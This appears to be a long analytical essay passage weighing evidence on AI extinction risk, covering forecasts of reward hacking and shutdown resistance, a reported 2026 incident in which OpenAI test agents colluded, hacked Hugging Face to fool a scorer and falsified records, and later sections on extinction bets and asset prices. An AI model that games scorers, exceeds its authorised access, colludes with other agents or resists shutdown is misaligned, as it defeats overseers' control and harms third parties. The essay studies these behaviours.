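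The case about delusions helps Yudkowsky and Soares most. They say that a model will explain, when asked, why encouraging a delusion is harmful, and will then encourage one several hours into a conversation. This bears on the earlier dispute about GPT-4's grasp of human values, because it is an example of an AI that can describe good behaviour but doesn't follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can only speculate about the reason. Training may have given the model a drive for some peculiar kind of user satisfaction, or the model may lose access to what it knows during a long conversation, which would be a fault of ability rather than motive.

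Some of the appendix's other examples look less human than the main six. When copies of a model talk to one another for long enough, they can drift into strange gibberish. GPT-5 writes tortured prose that other models rate as delightful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing Minecraft, repeatedly walled other players into a small box to protect them. The appendix also cites "jailbreaks", which are odd inputs devised to make a model break its rules. Barnett and colleagues answer that jailbreaks reveal little about a superintelligence, since there is no reason to think an adversary will choose its inputs. That answer doesn't cover the gibberish or the Minecraft behavior, because nobody was trying to provoke the model in those cases.

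### Rare behaviour and human behaviour

Misbehaviour can be rare and still produce a long list of examples. If a chatbot encourages a delusion in one conversation in a million, and people hold a billion conversations a day, it will happen 1,000 times a day. Yudkowsky and Soares do not give rates, and their examples depend on who was looking for misbehaviour. They say that Claude appears so often because Anthropic is the only company that sets up the relevant tests. They also write that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated "regularly", while Anthropic reported that it did so "occasionally".

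However, a low rate across all conversations is not very reassuring about unusual situations. A person may be honest every day for years because nobody has offered him a large bribe. The rate in the killing scenario was nine out of ten, which is far from rare, although the scenario was contrived. The rate that matters is how often AIs misbehave when they have both a reason and an opportunity.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good argument for giving bad behaviour more weight than good, because misbehaviour that survives training to seem friendly is more informative than the friendliness that the training produced. But they also suggest that a friendly model may only be playing a role, and the same doubt applies to a model that threatens somebody in a staged test. They allow for this when they say that the models in the killing scenario showed, "or at least acted out", a willingness to kill.

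Human motives would not necessarily be safe either. Barnett and colleagues note that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making people more intelligent, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to them. A reader commenting on their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called the question of alien preferences a red herring. He wrote that people want different things, and that one superintelligent person pursuing selfish aims might well cause a disaster. If he is right, evidence that AIs resemble people would undermine the book's account of AI goals without showing that AIs are safe. That evidence should still lower the estimate of the risk for someone who thinks almost no goal that training produces would let people survive, since many human goals would.

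Barnett and his co-founders also dispute the theory behind the list. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, as MIRI did with its example of contraceptives. But evolution could act only on genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts the whole network directly. Barnett and his colleagues think training is more like raising a child, who will reliably learn to think lending at interest is immoral if everyone around her thinks so. They conclude that developers do get what they train for.

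In the programming example, developers who reward a model whenever its program passes the tests may get a model that is very good at passing tests, including by faking them. This failure can happen without alien or human motives, because it requires only a difference between what people reward and what they want. Researchers had been discussing that difference for years.

### What people forecast beforehand

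The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made one of the earliest forecasts of this kind in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system with a goal would try to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this. For example, he wrote that without precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to break into other machines and copy itself.

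Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He held that a wide range of final goals would lead an AI to the same intermediate goals, such as surviving, improving its own abilities and gathering resources. He also warned in the book of a treacherous turn.

Other researchers focused on reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its objective. Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat, produced a rule that raised its own rating by claiming credit for other rules' discoveries. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so disables its own vision. They expected reward hacking to become more common as AIs and their surroundings grew more complex. That year, OpenAI described an AI that had learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and hitting the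 same targets for points, without finishing the race.

Some of these forecasts commit their holders to more than others. The reward hacking forecast gives a direction of change in systems that people can examine, and the programming example fits it well. But many optimists accept it too. Barnett and colleagues name reward hacking and flattery among the most plausible future risks from AI, so the forecast does little to distinguish their view from Yudkowsky's.

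Omohundro and Bostrom made bolder claims that were harder to check. Neither set a date or said how capable a system had to be, so a defender could always say that a well-behaved AI was not yet advanced enough. Neither forecast chatbots that flatter people or encourage their delusions. But they deserve credit for naming particular acts, such as resisting a shutdown, before any system was capable of them.

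The match between forecast and observation can also be weaker than it first appears. The research group Palisade reported an experiment in which an AI sabotaged its shutdown mechanism, and cited Omohundro's forecast. The AI researcher Neel Nanda investigated and concluded that the models had basically been confused about what they were supposed to do. A model may sabotage the mechanism out of confusion or to avoid being shut down, and only the second would be evidence for Omohundro's forecast.

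### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Some agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

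OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

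METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts, such as Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, had said that the AI was looking for the answers to its test. Faults in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents had started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

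This behavior matches the old forecasts much better than a rude chatbot does. The agents pursued a passing score at the expense of what it was meant to measure, and they broke into other machines to do so, as Omohundro had said a chess robot would. However, he expected the robot to seek copies of itself and resources, whereas the agents were looking for information about a test.

Other details fit the imitation theory. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and others pressured them to do it. A system that cared only about its own score would not have volunteered. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) remarks that the exchanges looked "eerily like a bunch of people" talking. It also points out that models communicate in English because people build them to, which is a reason not to read too much into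 the tone. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* similarly objects to writers who say that the agents were giddy with excitement or sacrificed themselves.

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records that METR examined. This resembles the concealment that pessimists expect from an AI with bad goals. In the cases METR saw, though, the agents' written reasoning was always about deceiving the scorer, not people. METR also didn't describe any plan to kill or overpower anyone, so Barnett and colleagues can still say that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs making one.

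People who had expected trouble did not predict the form it took. One of the investigators wrote afterwards that she had been wrong about the number of agents, how much they communicated, their goals, how readily they helped one another and their attempts to alter records. A member of the LessWrong team similarly wrote in the forum's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* that he had expected ruthless and deceptive behaviour in pursuit of arbitrary goals, but had made no accurate predictions about the details. The general theory therefore earns some credit for a prediction, but any explanation of the agents' loyalty to one another has so far been fitted to the evidence afterwards.

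The agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded the three questions whose answers would help most in deciding between alien drives, imitation and a badly designed test: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators could not run new experiments on the main model involved, and they relied on another OpenAI model to read most of the records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where the report notes otherwise.

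### How pessimists and sceptics read the incidents

The attack was one of several incidents that summer. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations since April, during safety tests that its staff had set up wrongly. According to Live in the Future's *AI Weekly* (2026), Meta soon reported a similar failure, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of the 122 cybersecurity challenges it ran. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

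Models from several companies behaved in similar ways, so one company's carelessness is a less likely explanation. But the incidents are not independent, because the companies train their models by similar methods and found many of the failures in the same kind of test, asking an AI to hack something. Four reports of this kind are weaker evidence about AIs in general than four reports from unrelated uses would be.

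Pessimists mostly said they had expected the Hugging Face incident. Scott Alexander collected reactions in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said this was the first security incident he felt "viscerally". This puzzled Alexander, who thought anyone who had read about AI risk should have considered such an event completely predictable. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls the incident the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching dangerous levels of ability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points to exercises the institute ran in April and June 2025, in which participants rehearsed an urgent loss of control at an AI company. These show that the institute took the possibility seriously beforehand, but people can rehearse an event without estimating how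 probable it is.

Conservation of expected evidence implies that an event a pessimist expected should not change his mind much. Suppose he is 90% sure that training gives AIs dangerous unintended goals, and thinks an incident like this 95% likely by the end of 2026 if he is right and 50% likely if he is wrong. The incident should raise his confidence only to 94%. If 2026 had passed without one, his confidence should have fallen to 47%. A sceptic who accepts the same two likelihoods but starts at 10% should rise to 17%.

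Sceptics gave several reasons for people to revise their views only slightly or not at all. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes three that readers sent to its author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic. Some called the attack a marketing stunt, which is hard to believe when the company lost control of its own models and failed to notice for days. Others said that AIs have no intentions, but a break-in does the same damage whether or not it was intended. A third group said that the models were repeating hacker stories from their training data. Platformer considers this beside the point, since a company under attack won't care where the idea came from. But it matters a great deal for choosing between theories, because if the agents were copying stories, developers might be able to change the behaviour by changing the training data.

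Other commentators blamed the agents' surroundings rather than their goals. Haldar considers the attack a systems problem more than an alignment problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses "normal accident" for the kind of failure that complicated, closely connected systems tend to produce. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader noted that about 30–40% of the programs in the test were impossible to break into by the required method, and that impossible tasks are well known to make AIs cheat. These explanations cover the agents' motive and opportunity, but they don't explain why so few agents reported that the task was impossible or refused to take part. At least one did refuse, after concluding that the activity was malicious.

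Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who is worried about AI, cautioned that the attack might not show that alignment training fails, because he suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no such training. He was also not sure that the training would have prevented the attack. His suspicion weakens the incident as evidence against the view that it is easy to make AIs helpful, since that view does not claim that it takes no effort, but it does not affect the evidence from released models.

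According to Alexander, the economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how little harm the attack did. Alexander replied that the first symptom of a cancer may be only a mild cough, and that a hurricane begins with light rain. He is right that a small first incident does not limit how harmful later ones could be. Even so, the mild outcome is some evidence against the view that the first serious escape would do great damage.

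Almost no one in Alexander's collection put a number on their change of mind. Kokotajlo was the clearest exception, and he became more hopeful. After the attack, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. Alexander calculated from Kokotajlo's estimates that the letter had raised the chance of human survival by a single-digit number of percentage points, and agreed with him. The increase came from people's response to the danger, not from the agents' behavior. In the opposite camp, the safety researcher Davidad's P(doom) is "down to 5%", according to the title of StationLM's *Alignment with Awakening*, but he had lowered it before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

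### The evidence from ordinary use

Barnett and colleagues base their own case on the everyday behavior of AIs. Millions of people use them in situations that never appeared in training, often after giving them new tools, and the AIs mostly do as they are told. Models also became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, which Barnett and colleagues cite as a success for releasing systems and then fixing their faults.

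This record is good evidence that developers can make AIs useful and polite, which was not obvious in advance. Someone who became more worried in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and threatened a professor, should have become somewhat less worried as developers learned to prevent such outbursts. The record is less informative about AIs that work for days with little supervision, because in most conversations a chatbot has nothing to gain by misbehaving. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did have something to gain, and most of those that found the message board joined in.

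Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". This counts against the view that today's models are about to cause a disaster, but the rating comes from the model's developer and covers one model at its present level of ability. Yudkowsky and Soares think that current AIs are too weak to kill everyone, so they could accept the rating without changing their P(doom).

A study from August 2026, in which automated AI researchers mitigated ten alignment failures, bears more directly on their theory. If AIs can help to correct faults as quickly as new ones appear, the gradual method that Barnett and colleagues recommend becomes more credible. The repairs would also need to hold in situations unlike the tests, because a model that had only learned to recognise the tests would seem to have improved too.

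## Bets on human extinction and the problem of collecting

An ordinary bet on extinction gives a pessimist nothing to win. Suppose he and an optimist each stake $100 on whether AI will have killed everyone by 2030. If humanity survives, he loses $100, and if it doesn't, he will be dead and unable to collect. Better odds don't help, because they only increase a payout he won't be alive to receive.

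Yudkowsky suggested a way around the problem in *The Apocalypse Bet*, an essay of 9 August 2007. Someone who expects the world to end in 2030 would pay a fixed sum every year to someone who expects it to end in 2020. If the world still existed in 2020, the second person would pay back twice that sum every year until 2030. In Yudkowsky's example the payments began in 2010, so the first person would get back double each payment ten years later, equivalent to lending the money at about 7.2% a year.

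Hanson replied that such bets would only reproduce interest rates. Interest rates depend both on whether people expect to have to repay and on how much they prefer having money sooner, and he thought the two would be very hard to separate. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay saying that Hanson had shown why the idea wouldn't work.

In a prepaid extinction bet, the optimist pays first and the pessimist repays more later if humanity survives. Caplan (2017) announced such a bet on Econlib in January 2017, after sending Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. This arrangement gives Yudkowsky an extra $100 to spend before the end if he is right, and Caplan a profit if he is not.

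### Four prepaid bets

Caplan (2026) writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colbourn accepted it that year. Colbourn supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. He said in 2024 that he had already tried to interest Caplan in a bet, so Caplan may never have received the offer. By 2026, Colbourn had made two similar bets with other people.

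*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the larger of the two bets. Vasco Grilo had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think that money does more good for farmed animals. He guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was about one in ten million a year. Colbourn thought that AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom if it came. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and in return Colbourn promised to pay him €20,000 in January 2028, which Grilo plans to pass on to an animal charity.

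*Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes the other agreement. The paper's pseudonymous writer gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch in return for two later payments from Colbourn.

| Bet | Paid first | Repayment, adjusted for inflation | Term | Condition for repayment | Implied interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, January 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years, to 1 January 2030 | Biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface | 5.5% |
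| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 years, to January 2028 | Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027 | 21% |
| bruce–Colbourn, March 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | 2.8 years to the last payment | More than 1 billion biological humans are alive at each date | 21% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Less than 4 years, to 1 January 2030 | The same as for Caplan–Yudkowsky | 19–24%, depending on the month |

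The implied interest rate is the yearly real rate at which the sum first paid would grow to equal the repayment. For Caplan and Yudkowsky it is 2^(1/13) − 1, or 5.5%, the figure Caplan himself gave. The other rates are calculated the same way from the terms. The gift deed returns only one and a half times the original sum, and bruce calls its odds less favourable than Grilo's. But Colbourn owed a large part of the money after sixteen months, so the yearly rate is about the same.

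His first payment was due in July 2026, when the world had more than 8 billion people. Neither party seems to have said publicly whether he made it.

All four conditions concern extinction or something close to it, so they leave out some AI catastrophes. Under Caplan's published terms, he wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, whatever AI controls by then. Yudkowsky would therefore owe him $200 after the kind of takeover Kokotajlo expects, in which humanity keeps a very small fraction of the universe. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI they control, although he would be dead and unable to collect. If people seem to be alive and nobody knows of any AGI, the world counts as intact even if an AI might be deceiving everyone. The gift deed's threshold of 1 billion is looser and would release Colbourn from his debt if a catastrophe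 killed nine people in ten.

### What a bettor reveals by accepting

None of the bettors published a general rule for how likely a pessimist must think extinction is before one of these bets is worth taking, but simple accounting gives one. Let R be the repayment divided by the initial payment, T the term in years, and r the yearly real return the pessimist can earn elsewhere. Let p be the probability he gives to a catastrophe that releases him from repaying.

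Suppose first that he has a good use for money now. For each euro he receives, he will owe R euros after T years with probability 1 − p. Setting aside enough today to cover R would cost R / (1 + r)^T, so he gains if

1 > (1 − p) × R / (1 + r)^T,

which is the same as

p > 1 − (1 + r)^T / R.

Grilo assumed a real return of 5%, the long-run average for global stocks. At that rate €1 grows to about €1.20 in 3.67 years, so the break-even probability on his terms is 1 − 1.20/2, or 40%. Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%, which by this calculation made the bet worth about €1,640 to him at the start.

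The answer changes if the pessimist wants the money only for a future in which people survive, such as for retirement. If he invests what he receives, then for each euro he has (1 + r)^T when the bet ends and owes R. He loses whenever R exceeds (1 + r)^T, for any p below 1. On Grilo's terms, €10,000 would grow to about €11,960, leaving him €8,040 short of the €20,000 he owes. If he were 90% sure of doom, he would be less likely to suffer this loss, but he would still have no gain to offset it.

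A participant in an online discussion of AI and interest rates used an example to show how much the two calculations can differ. Alice and Bob agree that there is a 50% chance the Earth will explode tomorrow. Bob offers Alice $1 million today in exchange for her $1.5 million holiday home the day after tomorrow. If Alice counts the money as soon as she has it, she gains $1 million and has a 50% chance of losing a $1.5 million home, for an expected gain of $250,000. If she counts only what she has after surviving tomorrow, she has a 50% chance of being $500,000 poorer, an expected loss of $250,000. The right calculation depends on whether she can do anything worth $1 million to her in one day.

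Colbourn did have a use for the money in 2024, which was to fund PauseAI. He thought a donation then would do far more good than one twice as large in 2028. On that assumption, the bet would be worthwhile even if he thought extinction very unlikely. He also expected his start-up and cryptocurrency investments to return more than 200% over the period if humanity survived. At that rate €10,000 would become more than €30,000, so he could repay Grilo and keep a profit even if extinction were impossible. His acceptance of the bet is therefore poor evidence of his P(doom), and his statement that he put it at about 50% for this period is much better evidence.

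The break-even probability also depends on which return the pessimist could get elsewhere, especially in a long bet.

| Real return available elsewhere | Break-even probability, Caplan–Yudkowsky | Break-even probability, Grilo–Colbourn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 50% | 50% |
| 2% a year | 35% | 46% |
| 5% a year | 6% | 40% |

Over 13 years, a change of three percentage points in the return moves the threshold from 35% to 6%, which quantifies Hanson's objection. Caplan seems to have seen the problem too, since he described his bet with Yudkowsky as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

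The same break-even probability applies to the optimist, who expects to gain if he thinks the chance of going unpaid, through extinction or the pessimist's default, is below it. If Caplan could have earned 5% elsewhere, he needed to be at least 94% sure in 2017 that Yudkowsky would repay him. Grilo needed to be only 60% sure. A higher rate therefore lowers the confidence in repayment that the optimist needs, but raises the probability the pessimist must assign to extinction for the bet to be worthwhile.

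This explains why some people worried about AI offered to bet against Colbourn on terms like Grilo's. Someone who gave extinction by the end of 2027 a 20% chance would be far more worried than Grilo and would still expect to profit from Grilo's side of the bet. A pessimist can also refuse Colbourn's side without doubting the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If he gives a 95% chance of catastrophe once somebody builds a superintelligence, but only a 10% chance that anyone will build one by 2028, his probability of catastrophe in that period is 9.5%, so he should decline any bet with a break-even probability of 40%.

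Colbourn would have preferred a five-year term but shortened it to get the bet made. Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for human extinction was slightly later than January 2028.

### How ordinary loans limit what a bet can show

A bank loan, like a prepaid extinction bet, won't be repaid if everyone dies. One reader pointed out to Colbourn that every contract presumably contains an unwritten clause excusing both sides if humanity goes extinct. A pessimist can therefore get the main benefit of a prepaid extinction bet by borrowing money, and the lender doesn't need an opinion about AI.

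Another reader thought Colbourn had made a bad bet for this reason. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 after four years. At a real interest rate of 10%, he would owe about €14,190 after 3.67 years, compared with €20,000 under the bet. He would be better off with the loan if humanity survives, and would owe nothing either way if it doesn't.

More generally, someone who can borrow at a real rate b should refuse any bet in which R is greater than (1 + b)^T. If we put this maximum into the earlier formula, the highest break-even probability of any bet he should accept is

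1 − ((1 + r) / (1 + b))^T.

With b at 10%, r at 5% and a term of 3.67 years, the limit is about 16%. A pessimist who puts the probability of extinction at 20% and one who puts it at 95% should both accept bets up to that limit and refuse Grilo's terms, because they can borrow more cheaply from a bank. No bet that either has reason to take can therefore show that his probability is higher than about 16%.

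The limit rises to 28% if the pessimist can borrow only at 15%. It also rises with the length of the bet, reaching 45% over 13 years at the original rates. But a longer bet is more sensitive to the return he can earn elsewhere, so it is less clear what his acceptance means.

Real loans are less convenient than the ones in this comparison. Colbourn said he could not get a bank loan because he had no stable income, and that lenders had turned him down for a mortgage despite his assets. He could borrow at about 10%, but only by putting up his cryptocurrency as collateral and with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%. Many loans also require the borrower to start repaying at once, so a pessimist might repay much of the debt before the catastrophe he expects.

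Grilo didn't think cheaper loans were a reason to reject a good bet. In his view, a pessimist should borrow from banks until the next loan would cost as much as the bet, and then take the bet too. This is right for a pessimist who has used up his cheap credit, and the limit does not apply to him. However, an optimist has reason to be cautious about making an unsecured loan to someone who has already borrowed all he can.

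### Security, default and the courts

The optimist could ask the pessimist to lock up the repayment in advance. In an exchange with Colbourn, Yudkowsky argued that this would remove any financial reason for the pessimist to bet, and some readers of Grilo's post agreed. They said that if Colbourn had €20,000 to lock away, he would do better to give €10,000 of it to PauseAI and not bet.

The argument still holds if the locked money earns interest. At 5% a year, Colbourn would have to set aside about €16,720 in 2024 to have €20,000 in January 2028. He would receive €10,000 but lose the use of €16,720, so he would have €6,720 less to spend before any extinction. Full security therefore puts every pessimist in the same position as someone who values money only if humanity survives, and he loses by betting, whatever his P(doom).

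Colbourn answered that he would keep about half his money for the long term anyway, because he gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting more than five years. Locking up savings he didn't intend to touch would not change what he could spend. But he could instead give €10,000 of those savings to PauseAI. If humanity survived, he would have about €11,960 less than if he had left the money invested, whereas the bet would cost him €20,000. His reply works better for property that is hard to sell in part, such as the house in Manchester he offered as security.

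If the pessimist provides no security, the optimist has to trust him to repay. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 essay observed that a firm believer in a coming apocalypse would probably have spent everything by the date he expected it. Bankruptcy law would then protect him from his creditors. The more sincerely the pessimist believes in an early end, the less reason he has to save for repayment. Someone told Colbourn that nobody could therefore rationally accept such a bet in good faith.

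Colbourn replied that he put the probability of doom at perhaps 60%, which left a substantial chance that he would have to face anyone he cheated. He also said he valued his reputation more than the money. And he objected to the attitude, because he thought people seizing short-term gains at everyone else's expense had created much of the danger from AI. A participant in another discussion suggested setting the repayment date a year after the bet is decided, so that a pessimist who had spent everything would have time to earn it back.

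Grilo thought he needed a 60% chance of full repayment to justify the bet, and he expected to receive about 90% of the money. That estimate lowers his expected return from 21% a year to about 17%. He gave almost no weight to extinction, so practically all the risk he saw was that Colbourn might not pay. When an optimist demands a high rate from a pessimist he doesn't trust, the rate reflects that distrust more than his view of AI.

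Courts may not be much help in collecting from Colbourn. The reader who had compared the bet to a loan warned him that a court might treat the agreement as unenforceable gambling. If the agreement were secured on his house, it might also break the rules on mortgages, or count as usury because of its high implied interest rate. Colbourn himself had heard that such an agreement would probably be unenforceable. Smart contracts, which are programs that transfer cryptocurrency automatically, would avoid the courts, but he would have to deposit far more than he owed in case the price of the cryptocurrency fell.

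The gift deed was an attempt to solve this problem. Each side promises a gift, with Colbourn's gifts depending on the size of the world's population, so neither has to ask a court to enforce a wager. bruce published a template for others to use and improve, but warned that it did not guarantee enforcement.

### Publicity and credit

Colbourn said he bet mainly to show how seriously he took the danger. He hoped to attract attention and persuade others to take it seriously too. He would have preferred to bet against an "effective accelerationist", someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, because a bet between two people who both care about AI risk makes a weaker public statement.

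One critic thought it slightly harmful to present a bet as a disagreement about probabilities when the bettor expects to lose money and make up for it in publicity. He gave the example of the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who in 2023 conceded a bet that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days. Readers learn less from anyone's bet if they know that some people bet to advertise. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose, citing what he saw as a 50% chance of never repaying and his hopes for his investments.

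We can estimate how much each pessimist would have spent on publicity if he secretly thought extinction impossible. At a real return of 5%, the $200 Yudkowsky promised to pay in 2030 was worth about $106 in 2017. He received $100, so a complete sceptic could have taken his side for a net cost of about $6. Colbourn's debt to Grilo was worth about €16,720 in 2024, so pretending to fear extinction would have cost him about €6,720. Few people would pay that much to advertise a danger they didn't believe in, so Colbourn's bet is good evidence that he is sincere.

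Even so, only two pessimists have made the four bets, and one of them made three. Before his agreement with Grilo, Colbourn had advertised a similar offer on X for nearly a year, at stakes of up to $250,000, and had found one taker, for about $30. After Grilo's post, several people offered to bet against Colbourn, some for six-figure sums, but he had trouble finding a way to guarantee that he would pay. The small number of bets may therefore reflect these practical obstacles as well as a shortage of sincere pessimists.

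The winner of a bet usually gains credit for good judgment as well as money, but prepayment gives the pessimist only the money. If humanity survives until 2030, Caplan can add another win to a betting record that Yudkowsky already admired, but if AI kills everyone before then, nobody will be left to credit Yudkowsky.

Suppose that the true risk of extinction is 10% a year, and a pessimist and an optimist make a new one-year bet every January. There is a 59% chance that people will still be alive after five years, in which case the optimist will have won all five bets, just as if the risk had been zero. Nobody can therefore compare the two sides' judgment by counting wins, as Caplan does for ordinary bets. Bets on events that come before a catastrophe avoid this problem, because both sides can expect to be alive when the bet is settled.

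### Whether sincere pessimists would borrow heavily

Caplan also makes an argument in his 2026 post that doesn't require anyone to bet with him. He says he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. Pessimists have a good excuse for refusing his bets because cheaper loans are available, so it is reasonable to ask why they don't take out those loans.

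*You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom's account of putting a similar question to a computer science professor, who had told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of making humanity extinct in ten years or so. Bloom asked whether the professor was saving for retirement and his children's education, and the professor avoided the question. Bloom suspected that the belief had no effect on how the professor lived.

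How much a pessimist should change his spending depends on how likely he thinks doom is, and how soon. A participant in the discussion of interest rates considered a woman with $5 million in savings and future earnings, who would normally spend $100,000 a year for 50 years. He assumed that the benefit of spending rises with its logarithm, so that going from $100,000 to $200,000 a year helps as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. If she learns that the world has a 50% chance of ending in five years, and she can borrow without interest, her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for the first five years and $91,000 a year after that.

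But the new plan benefits her only about as much as a 3% rise in her yearly spending would, and interest on what she borrowed could easily cancel that gain. If the chance of doom within five years is 90%, the same method implies that she should spend about $526,000 a year at first and $53,000 a year if she survives, and the benefit is equivalent to a 77% rise. Caplan's inference is therefore a serious challenge to someone who is nearly certain of an early catastrophe, but not to someone who gives it an even chance.

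A bet is also a weak challenge to a pessimist who is sure of doom but unsure when it will come. *You can't really bet on doom* imagines someone who bets his money on a collapse between 2028 and 2030. Those years instead bring unprecedented economic growth, and he has to pay his debts before an AI destroys civilisation in 2032, even though he was right about the danger.

One reader of the essay gave a more general reason for keeping retirement savings. If there is a 95% chance that the universe will disappear overnight, we should plan for the 5% chance that it won't, because our plans matter only in that case. Card players reason this way when they can win only if the next card is the one they need. This reasoning works for money that a person wants to use later, but not for money he could enjoy tonight, since a good dinner has some value even if the universe disappears afterward.

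Many pessimists would rather spend money on preventing a catastrophe than on enjoying the time before one. *You can't really bet on doom* points out that many of the best-known pessimists devote much of their time and money to prevention, though it concedes that these are the ones people are most likely to hear about. This shows that their beliefs affect how they live, but not why they don't borrow heavily to fund prevention, as Colbourn in effect did. Some may have poor access to credit, or doubt that one more donation would make much difference.

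The essay gives most weight to social pressure. A campaigner who has spent his whole pension on a farewell tour and a bunker will find it harder to persuade a government minister to take him seriously. This is a fair point about people who need to influence others, but it doesn't apply to borrowing that nobody else would notice.

The most useful evidence concerns people who know they will die soon. The essay describes a large body of research in which they change their spending surprisingly little. A fatal diagnosis has moderate effects on donations, investment and spending, and medical spending rises. Nobody concludes from this that dying patients disbelieve their doctors. The comparison is imperfect, because a dying person may want to leave money to family, while a believer in human extinction expects to have no heirs. Even so, the research suggests that many sincere pessimists would not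 borrow either.

Suppose that 10% of sincere pessimists would borrow heavily and tell people about it, and that 1% of insincere ones would. If Caplan is 80% sure that a pessimist is sincere and then learns that the pessimist has not done so, his confidence should fall only to about 78%. Caplan's argument would be strong only if heavy borrowing were normal among sincere pessimists. If 90% of them would do it, the same discovery would lower Caplan's confidence to about 29%. Someone as certain as Bloom's professor might belong to such a group, if a bank would lend to him and he wanted to spend the money on himself.

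## Asset prices as a test of expectations

Caplan asks why pessimists don't borrow heavily. Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, asks why they don't bet against the stock market, which doesn't require finding an optimist who trusts them to repay. In his October 2024 post *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, he wrote that many pessimists tell him "there is no way to short the apocalypse". He answered that they could profit from early signs of trouble and spend the money relieving suffering in Somalia for a few years before the end. He repeated the challenge in his August 2026 post *Mistakes in financial economics*, arguing that people's short positions, "whether explicit or implicit", show what they really believe.

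### What a short sale pays

A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and later buys another to give back to the lender. If she sells at $100 and buys at $60, she keeps $40, less the lender's fee and any dividends she owes. If the price rises to $150 instead, she loses $50, and her possible loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. Her broker will also demand more cash as the price rises and will close the position if she can't provide it. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* points out that someone who is right about an eventual crash can go broke waiting for it.

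A short seller profits only if the price falls while she still has time to buy the share back and spend the gain. If share prices reach a record on Monday and everyone dies on Tuesday, she has made nothing. A short sale therefore tests whether someone expects a visible decline in prices, and a person can expect extinction without expecting prices to fall first.

In his 2026 post, Cowen recommends buying put options, which avoid the risk of unlimited loss. A put gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. If that price is far below the current market price, the option is cheap and pays off only in a crash. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such options, keeping the rest of one's savings invested as usual, and treating the cost as insurance.

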